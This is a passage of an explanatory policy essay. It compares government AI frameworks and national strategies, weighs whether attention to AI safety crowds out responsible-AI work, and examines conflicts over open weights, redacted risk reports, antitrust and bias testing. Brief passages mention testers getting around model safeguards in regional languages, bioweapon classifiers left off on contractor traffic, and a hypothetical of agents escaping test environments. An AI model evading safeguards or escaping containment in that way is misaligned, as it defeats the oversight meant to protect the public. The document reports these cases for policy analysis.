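
The index doesn't measure whether policies work or how AI affects people's lives. It also leaves out the conduct of AI companies, and it counts only national or federal frameworks, so California's SB 53 doesn't raise the US score.

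### What governments have written and done

For 14 of the 17 topics, the table gives the shares of countries with a framework or an activity on each. These shares are easier to interpret than the scores. An activity can be anything from a new regulator to a training course.

| Topic | Countries with a framework | Countries with a government activity |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | 58% | 28% |
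| Human oversight | 53% | 26% |
| Retraining workers | 53% | 57% |
| Fairness | 53% | 34% |
| AI literacy | 53% | 64% |
| Safety and security | 51% | 36% |
| Redress for people harmed | 43% | 24% |
| Children's rights | 41% | 27% |
| Gender equality | 41% | 30% |
| Misinformation and violence | 36% | 35% |
| Labour protection | 29% | 22% |
| Environmental impact | 27% | 21% |
| Public procurement | 26% | 18% |
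| Disclosure of government systems | 18% | 16% |

Governments seem to prefer helping people adapt to AI over restricting what employers and officials do with it. Far more countries have a framework for retraining workers than for protecting them, and the difference in activities is even bigger. Many countries want AI to be transparent in general, but few require public bodies to disclose the AI systems they use. This is unsurprising because retraining meets little opposition, while labour protection costs employers money and disclosure exposes ministries to complaints.

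Labour protection is also uneven across regions. Of the 39 countries with a framework, 25 are in Europe. Only 5 percent of the African countries in the index have one, although many of AI companies' data labellers and content moderators work there. There are even fewer frameworks on AI's environmental impact (36), and only 6 of them have legal force.

The researchers measured the implementation gap by looking for at least one related government activity on each topic for which a country had a framework. They found one in 55 percent of cases, with 66 percent in developed economies and 45 percent in developing ones, which they call the Global South. Some governments may have done more than they published. But the test was easy to pass, because one activity was enough and the most common activities were courses, workshops and similar programmes. Adams and colleagues found training of this kind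 in 70 countries, but independent oversight bodies in only 28 and systems for monitoring and evaluation in 22. The share of frameworks that anybody enforces is therefore probably well below 55 percent.

In a foreword to the report, Robert Opp of the UN's development agency argues that developing countries' low scores for implementation shouldn't be read as a lack of ambition, because many of these governments are short of money, technical staff and bargaining power with suppliers. This probably explains much of the gap, but even rich countries showed no activity in a third of cases, so money can't be the whole explanation.

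Developing countries have added frameworks quickly. Between the 2024 and 2026 editions, the average number of topics their frameworks covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7, an increase of 83 percent. The average in developed countries rose from 8.2 to 11.1, or 35 percent. The gap still widened, from 5.7 topics to 6.4, because developed countries started far ahead. The framework on a topic is also more often nonbinding in the Global South (78 percent of cases) than in developed countries (42 percent).

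Most of the recent growth in binding rules comes from the EU AI Act. It accounts for 51 of the 76 cases the researchers recorded in which a country gained binding coverage of a topic, spread over 21 member states. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the act's start in 2025 as only a first phase. The act's main protections against unfair decisions, the postponed duties for high-risk systems, haven't started.

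Peru is the main exception in the Global South. Its AI decree is binding, covers 13 of the index's topics and requires human-rights assessments for high-risk uses such as hiring. The decree appeared in September 2025, about three weeks before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so Peru's results in the index include it even though it could not yet have affected Peruvians.

### Is safety treated as a technical problem?

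Adams and colleagues also make a claim about how governments rank the aims. They argue that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and neglect the harm that AI does to people. They base this on three findings:

- About 30 countries have adopted their first framework on AI safety and security since the previous edition, and much of this policy is about reliability, resilience and protection from attack.
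- There is credible evidence that governments in 35 of the 135 countries used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk. More than half of these cases involved mass biometric surveillance.
- Only 36 percent of countries have a framework on misinformation and violence that AI makes easier, such as fake sexual images of real people.

These findings fit the claim, but other figures in the same report weaken it. Over the same period, 29 countries addressed gender and AI for the first time, so the growth in safety wasn't unusual. Slightly more countries have frameworks on fairness than on safety and security. Government activity is also nearly equal on the two topics that are supposed to show the imbalance, with 48 governments having acted on safety and security and 47 on misinformation and violence.

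The European figures also weaken the claim that countries are neglecting human harms in favour of technical safety. Ten of the countries with new safety frameworks are in Europe, and nine of those have them because of the EU AI Act. The researchers count the same act as a framework on children's rights, discrimination and misinformation, so those nine countries get credit for addressing both technical safety and human harms.

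Part of the result comes from how the researchers designed the index. They started from human rights and gave safety and security one topic out of 17, called "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability" in the 2024 edition. Most harms to people belong to other topics, so whatever the researchers filed under safety was likely to look technical. Adams and colleagues also don't report how many of the safety frameworks are purely technical, which is the most important number for their claim. If specialists in frontier safety had designed an index with one topic for fairness and 16 for dangerous models, they might have concluded that governments neglect safety. They could have cited Schwab and colleagues' finding that few provisions on general-purpose models are binding.

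The evidence of misuse matters in itself because it shows governments harming people with the technology they promise to govern. It doesn't show that attention to technical safety is the reason for the misuse. Testing that would require comparing countries that have safety frameworks with similar countries that don't. Four of the ten highest-scoring countries, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, are among the 35. Either good policy does little to prevent misuse or misuse is easier to detect in open countries, and the index doesn't show which explanation is right.

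A framework against misinformation doesn't necessarily protect people. Adams and colleagues praise Bangladesh's Cyber Security Ordinance of 2025 for criminalising the use of digital tools, including AI, to spread harmful content such as misinformation and child sexual abuse material. But earlier Bangladeshi governments used digital-security laws to arrest journalists and critics. Depending on who enforces it, a law like this could protect women from fake nude photographs or silence people who criticise ministers.

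Technical safety is also hard to separate from human harm. In 2025 Singapore organised a safety test of AI systems in ten Asia-Pacific languages and nine countries. The testers got around the systems' safeguards more often in regional languages than in English. This technical weakness may leave people who speak Thai or Vietnamese less protected than English speakers.

The data better support a narrower version of the claim, that governments write policy more often on general qualities of AI systems, such as transparency, fairness and security, than on particular harms to workers, children or victims of abuse. In this version, safety is just one of the favoured topics, along with several responsible-AI principles.

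The cut-off date limits what the index can show about 2026. The EU's ban on nudification apps and India's labelling rules, both responses to human harms, came later, as did leaders' requests for mandatory testing of frontier models. Such testing differs from the reliability and security that the index mostly associates with safety. The third edition will cover the period up to September 2027 and should show whether requests like these became policy.

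### What national strategies have in common

The other study looks only at what governments say in their national AI strategies, but it distinguishes their goals from how they plan to achieve them. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) found that 95 countries had published such a strategy by the end of 2025. It analysed 74 strategies that were publicly available in English, including updated versions, and three regional ones, from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

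Researchers read each strategy for its goals, its approaches to reaching them and its commitments to particular principles. They recorded only whether each item on their list was present, so a passing mention counts as much as a whole chapter.

The most common goals in the 74 strategies are support for national AI research (71) and ethical use of AI (68). Most governments also want to build national capacity (61) and become a leader in AI (59). Only 23 strategies include human rights among their goals, and 15 include national security. Faveri and Bhasin think security may be rare because many countries deal with it in separate documents.

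Judging by these numbers, most governments seem to see ethics as a condition on how they pursue AI and economic strength as the reason for pursuing it. That is a kind of ranking, but the figure of 23 probably exaggerates it, because the codebook also lists human rights under both the goal of AI leadership and ethical use. A government can therefore take rights seriously without its strategy being one of the 23. The restriction to English also excluded six Latin American strategies, including those of Chile and Colombia. In the Global Index, South and Central American countries are more likely than the world average to have frameworks on gender, labour protection and the environment, so the missing strategies may well contain more about rights than those in the sample.

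Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which a government uses ethical language without acting on it. Nearly all of the strategies promise ethical use, but fewer than 30 encourage public consultation and fewer than 30 focus on legislation. The Global Index gives this worry some support. Of the 135 countries it covers, 73 have a national AI policy, but the researchers found that governments had consulted civil society groups on the draft in only 37 cases.

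The strategy study is much less useful for finding out where safety ranks, because one of its categories, "Safe and Responsible AI", combines two of the three aims. A strategy that promises to test models for dangerous abilities and one that promises to treat job applicants fairly could both fall under it. Faveri and Bhasin suggest adding a category for safety frameworks in future work, since newer strategies give them more weight.

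They also conclude that national strategies are converging, especially since 2020, and define convergence as countries starting in different places and becoming more alike. But on the two items with the most agreement, support for research and a promise of ethical use, governments were mostly alike from the start. Of the 74 strategies, 26 date from 2017 to 2019. Only three of the 74 lack support for research, so at least 23 of the 26 early strategies must have included it. By the same reasoning, at least 20 of them promised ethical use.

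Dates also complicate the comparison between regional strategies and those of member states. African national strategies match the African Union's most closely, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little capacity used it as a blueprint. This may be true of recent strategies, but Mauritius published its strategy in 2018, six years before the African Union did. In Europe, Faveri and Bhasin found that the Commission emphasizes diversity and inclusion more than most member states do, while member states more often mention human rights and national security as goals. The EU's current strategy dates from 2025 and most of the national ones are older, so these differences don't show that member states ignored the Commission's priorities.

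## Whether attention to one aim crowds out the others

The Global Index on Responsible AI argues that governments treat safety as a technical problem and neglect the harm AI does to people, but its figures don't show that the first causes the second. Many critics of AI safety are sure that it does, arguing that warnings about a future catastrophe take attention, money and political effort away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the "Distraction Argument", and economists would call it crowding out.

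The dispute is mainly between two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics largely overlaps with responsible AI, while AI safety here mostly means frontier safety. Relations between them can be bad. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then new to safety work at OpenAI, said the two communities "despise each other".

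### The argument and its mirror image

The crowding-out argument has three premises:

1. Attention, money and political effort are limited.
2. Concern about future catastrophe draws on the same supply as concern about present harm.
3. Rules that help with both problems don't make up for what present harms lose.

If all three premises are true, more concern about catastrophe leaves people less protected today. The first premise is plainly true, but it does little to support the critics' conclusion. A city's budget is limited too, but that doesn't show that the fire brigade's money comes from the schools rather than the roads.

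The argument became popular in 2023, after two open letters from AI researchers and executives. One called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and the other said that preventing extinction should be a global priority. Häggström cites a *Nature* editorial from that June that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and quotes the AI critic Meredith Whittaker, who dismissed the danger as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Britain's House of Lords considered catastrophe unlikely but possible, and said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

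The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that humanity might not be here in five years. Within days a British weekly published Ball (2026), *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) describes an incident of the kind critics think people overlook. In spring 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had already taken off when officials discovered the mistake.

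This is an odd example of a harm that AI safety distracts from, because an invented report that could have started a war between two nuclear powers is both an ordinary software error and a potential catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field shouldn't draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other harms, and cases like this support that view. The second premise is hard even to state when that line is blurred.

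The argument also works in reverse, because lawmakers who spend a year on biased hiring software aren't spending that year preparing for severe risks. A bad enough catastrophe would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers the possibility that AI will replace humans as the dominant intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", though he wants people to confront those urgently too. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, relies on the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

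Few people in AI safety say that people in AI ethics should be quiet. Häggström expected to find both communities accusing each other of stealing attention, but found that the accusations came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He places himself mostly on the safety side, so he may notice attacks on it more easily. The difference could also arise because people who feel ignored have more reason to complain about attention than people who get plenty of it.

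### One supply or several

Häggström approaches the second premise by considering whether the supply of attention for AI's problems is fixed. If it is, any gain for safety is a loss for ethics. But warnings about catastrophe might persuade people that AI's problems in general deserve more attention, and some of the increase could go to ethics.

Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles a year about AI's dangers, 30 on catastrophe and 70 on present harms. Then extinction becomes a big story, and the number on catastrophe rises to 50.

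| | Catastrophe | Present harms | Present harms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 70 | 70% |
| After, with a fixed supply | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After, if editors make more room | 50 | 90 | 64% |

In the last row, present harms get 20 more articles but a smaller share of coverage. A critic who looks at shares will see crowding out, while a defender who counts articles will see the opposite, and both can be accurate about the same newspaper. Much of the dispute probably comes from this difference in measurement.

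Häggström cites two early studies of which effect is larger. One found that, by several measures of attention and resources, AI ethics gained substantially in the rest of 2023 after the open letters. The other, an experiment, found that people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more willing to support work on AI ethics problems. He warns that neither is conclusive. GPT-4 came out in the same spring as the letters and made almost everything about AI more newsworthy, so ethics might have gained even more without the talk of extinction.

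Concern about extinction doesn't seem to have crowded other AI risks out of the news, at least before 2026. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed articles from six regions. Existential threats came up in 9.0 percent of articles from Europe and the Middle East, the highest share in any region, while 52.2 percent of the European articles dealt with risks to society. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found, in a small sample of Swedish opinion pieces, that articles about short-term risks increased more after ChatGPT's release than articles about long-term risks.

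### What extinction headlines do to public concern

The best direct test is a set of three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

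Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's threat to human existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

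The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
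| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they tested 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four of the tests would appear statistically significant even if the headlines had no effect.

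If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers for immediate harm should be negative. Five of the six are positive, though only one of these is clearly more than chance. The sixth, from May, is a drop of 0.42 points that narrowly misses the threshold for statistical significance. The drop didn't recur in the June experiment, which was meant partly to check such results, and the June figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. However, people in May rated one statement of each kind, while people in June rated all of them.

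In every group in the June experiment, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. So the headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction, but they still found immediate harm more believable.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the second premise, in which people have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about governments, because participants could give every danger a ten, while a minister with room for one AI bill has to choose. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas a real debate goes on for months. Hoes put the result more carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in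 the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the finding about individuals but considers the effect on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

Polls from autumn 2026, when extinction was in the news for weeks, fit the experiments. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey published by Quinnipiac University Poll on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Yet 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. In the same survey, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. That share should have fallen if worries about extinction had been replacing everyday ones.

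Opinion research doesn't support the reverse claim either, that attention to present harms crowds out concern about severe risks. Campaigners worried about severe risks may even benefit from talking about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction haven't mobilised people for long. Several of the researchers work for campaign organisations, and they wrote before the events of 2026, which did mobilise people. Still, a voter who wants AI regulated to protect her job may well support a law on dangerous models too.

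### Two literatures that seldom meet

Researchers might be expected to fight over attention more than the public does, since their careers depend on it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose comparison of 3,555 papers showed how the two fields divide up AI's problems, also looked at how the fields treat each other. They distinguish four modes:

- Disengagement: a paper stays within its own field and doesn't seriously discuss the other.
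- Compartmentalised coexistence: it includes both fields' concerns side by side, without examining where they conflict.
- Critical bridging: it deals with the disagreements and still builds something that serves both fields.
- Radical confrontation: it engages with the other field in order to discredit it.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it engages with the other field's positions) and integration (how far it brings the two fields' ideas together). Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. Papers with high engagement and low integration were classed as confrontation, and those with high scores on both as bridging.

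Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers: all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rarer modes, and 100 others. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures are less reassuring than they look, because the human scores were no longer independent of the model.

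Of the papers with a full text, 95.4 percent were disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 showed coexistence, 59 bridging and 32 confrontation.

The word "disengagement" makes this sound worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores can't detect a refusal. A paper on measuring bias in credit scoring has no particular reason to discuss loss of control. The small number of confrontations is more telling. Fewer than one paper in a hundred attacks the other field, so the hostility common in newspaper columns is rare in the research itself. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 are ethics papers, which fits Häggström's impression.

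Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same field. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields, so a few people changing jobs could cut many of the connections.

Their data also give a reason to doubt that the gap is so deep. They classified papers by keywords, and 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The two fields were also almost the same size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. Neither field appears to have crowded out the other, though the choice of conferences affects these totals.

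Neither study measures policy. A government can fund both fields generously or cut one to pay for the other, whether or not their researchers work together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that funding, lobbying and institutions, which their study left out, may be the main causes of the conflict.

### Following the money

The second premise is most plausible for money, because a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. Safety work has attracted large sums. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause, received over $600 million for work on existential risk, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) guesses that people worried about extinction have raised close to a billion dollars in total. By comparison, in August 2023 the Ford Foundation granted $1.33 million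 over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, a well-known group working on bias.

This shows that the two sides have unequal funding, but not that one took money from the other. The institute's fortune was a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, and there is no sign that he would otherwise have given it to work on problems such as biased hiring software. The Ford grant was worth about four times as much per year as the one the same group had received in 2021. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms and public benefits. Funders of AI ethics thus gave more during the first major wave of extinction warnings, and some may have been reacting to it.

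Marcus instead thinks that every warning of extinction makes AI companies look more powerful and so brings them more investment, which would hurt all three aims. This is possible, but he gives no figures connecting the warnings to the investments, and investors had other reasons to invest, such as the companies' fast-growing sales.

Nobody seems to have tracked the spending of a group of ministries or foundations over several years, sorted it by aim, and worked out what each new safety grant replaced. Without that, comparing budgets reveals little about whether one aim crowds out another. Britain spends almost four times as much on its AI Security Institute as on its equality regulator, but the Treasury might not have given the regulator any of that money if the institute had never existed.

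The same gap makes it hard to judge institutional remits. The British institute's decision to leave bias to others is the clearest case of an official body dropping one aim to concentrate on another. Whether this set back responsible AI depends on whether another body took on the work and how many people it assigned. A shortage of specialists could matter more than a shortage of money, because people who can test a frontier model for bias can usually also test it for hacking skills, but they can't do both at once.

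### Does the word "safety" narrow the debate?

Some critics are more concerned with how politicians respond to present harms than with how much attention those harms get. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) accepts that the Biden administration included harms to workers and tenants in its idea of safe AI. But he fears that the word "safety" leads governments towards audits, standards and reporting, and away from asking whether companies should be collecting so much data or weakening workers' bargaining power at all. He compares this to the Truman administration's "right to safety", which began as protection for Black Americans against mobs but, according to the historian he follows, led to better-organised police forces and more people in prison.

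Chen is right that technical rules can leave basic objections unanswered, as Amsterdam's bias tests did. But those tests, like New York's bias audit, the most narrowly technical rule of all, came from people concerned about discrimination, not rogue superintelligence. Officials seem to like audits, whichever aim they are pursuing, because audits are easier to write into law than a redistribution of power.

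The usual reply is that the two camps want many of the same laws. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, by a writer from the safety community, points out that both camps supported the EU AI Act and Biden's executive order. It argues that industry is the real rival, and cites a finding that members of the European Parliament held two-thirds of their 2023 meetings about AI with companies and trade associations. It adds that Nick Clegg, then at Meta, urged people to focus on current problems rather than speculative ones. A company can evidently use the crowding-out argument to avoid rules on frontier models while doing little about present harms.

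Both sides can support the same law without benefiting equally from it. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's main protections against unfair decisions, while its duties for frontier models took effect on time. The critics predicted this outcome, and it weakens the reply that laws covering both aims will make up for any loss. But there is no evidence that people worried about catastrophe asked for the delay.

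The decline of safety as a political priority in 2025 offers a better test. That year, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and diplomats stopped putting safety first. If safety and responsible AI competed for the same limited political effort, responsible AI should have gained. Instead, Trump's action plan and the New Delhi declaration gave less priority to both and more to growth.

The critics have more support from the autumn of 2026, when safety returned to international declarations but fairness, bias and privacy did not. Those subjects had already disappeared in New Delhi, though, so the new concern about safety can't have driven them out. National policy also shows little sign of a fixed supply of attention, since the Global Index found about as many countries newly addressing gender as newly addressing safety. A few declarations and a count of documents can't settle the question,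 but they fit better with the two camps competing against growth for attention than against each other.

Attention to responsible AI and AI safety may also crowd out the public interest. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the talk of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms describes what AI may do to the Global South, and that wealthy countries' fear of extinction draws investment into a digital economy whose burdens fall on poorer countries. There is even less evidence that the public interest is crowded out than that responsible AI is, since the studies of headlines and papers compare only ethics with safety.

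The reverse claim, that attention to discrimination crowds out attention to severe risks, has the least support. Britain and the United States delayed or weakened rules on severe risks mostly to promote growth and industry. None of the five governments compared earlier appears to have delayed such a rule because it was too busy dealing with discrimination.

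## Where a measure for one aim works against another

A rule can serve one aim and damage another, even if concern about one aim doesn't crowd out concern about the others. This has happened with open-weight models, secret evidence about AI risk, talks between rival developers, bias tests and military contracts. Some of these conflicts would arise however well the rules were written, but others come mostly from poor design.

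### Models that nobody can recall

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, which makes it very useful for the public interest. The ministry with the benefits chatbot could run such a model on its own computers, so claimants' files would stay in-house and no supplier could double the price or withdraw the model. Researchers could also study it without asking permission or letting the developer edit their findings.

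The safety problem has the same cause. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, close accounts and fix a fault for every user overnight. Once people have their own copies, the company can only ask them to install a safer version. If 50,000 people have downloaded the model and 99.9 percent of them install the new version, 50 still have the faulty one. That is an excellent result if the fault was bad tax advice, but if the model helped with nerve agents, those 50 copies matter most, because people who want that help have no reason to update.

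Lawmakers have mostly avoided the conflict between shutdown requirements and open models. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Supporters of open models had objected that developers can't shut down copies on other people's machines, so the bill's sponsor limited the duty to copies the developer controls. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for other reasons. The Government of the Netherlands' version of the Paris Declaration also limits its shutdown promise to operations within the developers' control. Its signatories want to deal with the removal of safeguards while preserving the benefits of open weights, but they don't say what should happen if they can't do both.

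The EU AI Act exempts free, open models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. Even if the AI Office had a dangerous open model taken off the market, it couldn't do much about copies already downloaded.

Defenders of open weights ask how much help an attacker would get beyond what search engines and closed models already provide. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration made this comparison in July 2024 and concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights, and that the government should keep watching for dangers. This is the right comparison, but models have become much more capable since then, so the answer may have changed. Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 encourages open models, partly because many businesses and public bodies hold data they can't send to an outside supplier.

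The best argument for caution is that releasing an open model cannot be undone. Testers can miss a dangerous ability, and nobody can correct the mistake after release, whereas a six-month delay only makes a ministry wait six months longer for the model. Defenders of open release can rightly reply that dependence on a few large companies may also be hard to reverse, but it develops slowly enough for governments to respond.

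The conflict between access and safety is unavoidable for a model that could really help someone cause mass deaths, but not for the great majority of models. A rule against open weights in general would therefore greatly reduce access while adding very little safety. A better rule would require developers to test a model as if it had no safeguards, and to release the weights only if the result was acceptable. Developers can also leave some dangerous material, such as detailed virology, out of the training data, though this works less well for hacking, which uses much the same skills as ordinary programming.

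When a developer withholds a model's weights, outside scrutiny is easier to preserve than access. The developer can let selected researchers examine the weights on a secure computer. But this doesn't help a ministry that wants its own copy, and it lets the developer choose its examiners.

### Evidence the public can't see

A company that publishes everything it knows about its weaknesses helps the public judge it, but may also help attackers. It is therefore usually safest to publish a weakness after fixing it.

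Telling the public about a gap in a safeguard can help people exploit it if the gap is still open. Anthropic disclosed one such gap in its August 2026 risk report, after closing it. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that screen conversations to block help with biological weapons didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people used these platforms, producing some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An announcement in January would have told all of them that the classifiers wouldn't block their requests.

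The examples that made Jurkovic and colleagues think less of Anthropic's monitoring appeared only in the internal version of the same report. Readers of the public version had a more favorable picture of the monitoring than METR did, and they could not check which picture was right.

METR's own November report examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic's cuts to it were easier to see. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redaction, because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same documents might have reached a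 different conclusion.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. White, the company's head for Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title. He thought her reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety", and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

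If Anthropic has found ways to make AI research much faster, publishing them could speed up a race that the company says it wants to slow. But a company with no interest in safety would also keep them secret, to protect its lead, so outsiders can't tell from a refusal to publish which motive is behind it. A refusal to show the evidence in confidence to people who don't build AI would be harder to explain on safety grounds, though politicians' offices do leak information.

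Some secrecy towards the public is unavoidable, at least until a company has repaired the fault, but the information need not be kept from everyone. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office gets a fuller report than the public does, and a British law could give the AI Security Institute the same right. At present, the company under review also makes the final decision about what is sensitive. In the Paris Declaration, governments and companies promised to publish "non-sensitive" findings but did not settle who decides which findings are sensitive. An independent official who could read the redacted passages and reject some of the redactions would protect real secrets about as well as the current arrangement does.

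### Rivals who agree to slow down

A developer that spends three extra months on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. If all the leading developers slow down together, none falls behind the others. But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less than they would when competing.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay that called on the industry to cooperate to slow AI progress. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that reduces the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

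The subscribers take the danger of AI seriously. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control safety through private agreements. The subscribers don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from competition law.

To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Four executives praising the same idea on one day may not be enough, because rivals may legally act alike if each decides for itself. The plaintiffs would also have to show what subscribers lost. If a better model would have been worth an extra $5 a month and arrived two months late, each subscriber would lose $10, and ten million subscribers would lose $100 million. American courts triple the damages in these cases, so the companies would owe $300 million. Even if the suit looks weak, a cautious company lawyer might tell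 executives to stay out of such discussions.

If there was an agreement between competitors, safety would be a poor defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court answered that making exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

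Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government mediate the companies' talks or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption. Amodei's approach is slower but legally safer. However, the government would have to agree to grant a waiver, and Fortune reports that Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

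There are good reasons to keep any antitrust waiver narrow. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The companies settled without admitting the allegation. Executives who meet to discuss how fast to release models could just as easily discuss prices, or how to keep a cheaper competitor out.

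Much of what safety requires doesn't need a waiver from competition law. A company whose agents escape their test environment can warn other companies without agreeing with them on release dates. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Similar guidance on AI incidents would remove most of the conflict over sharing warnings and test methods. The Paris signatories have already endorsed sharing information between companies.

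An agreement on pace is different because it is meant to make progress slower than competition would. A private agreement cannot avoid this conflict with competition, but a law could set the pace instead, and it would also bind companies that had refused to join. White mentions that Amodei has since proposed legislation with a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Such a law could still protect the leading companies, so legislators would need to ask who gains from the limit as well as whether it makes anyone safer.

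### Bias tests that need private data

Fairness and privacy are both aims of responsible AI, but a company often can't check for unfairness without personal data that privacy law discourages it from collecting.

Suppose 5,000 people apply for a benefit and 100 of them are blind. Software turns down half of the blind applicants and 30 percent of everyone else. The overall refusal rate is 30.4 percent, almost the same as the rate for applicants who aren't blind. To find the problem, somebody has to know which applicants are blind.

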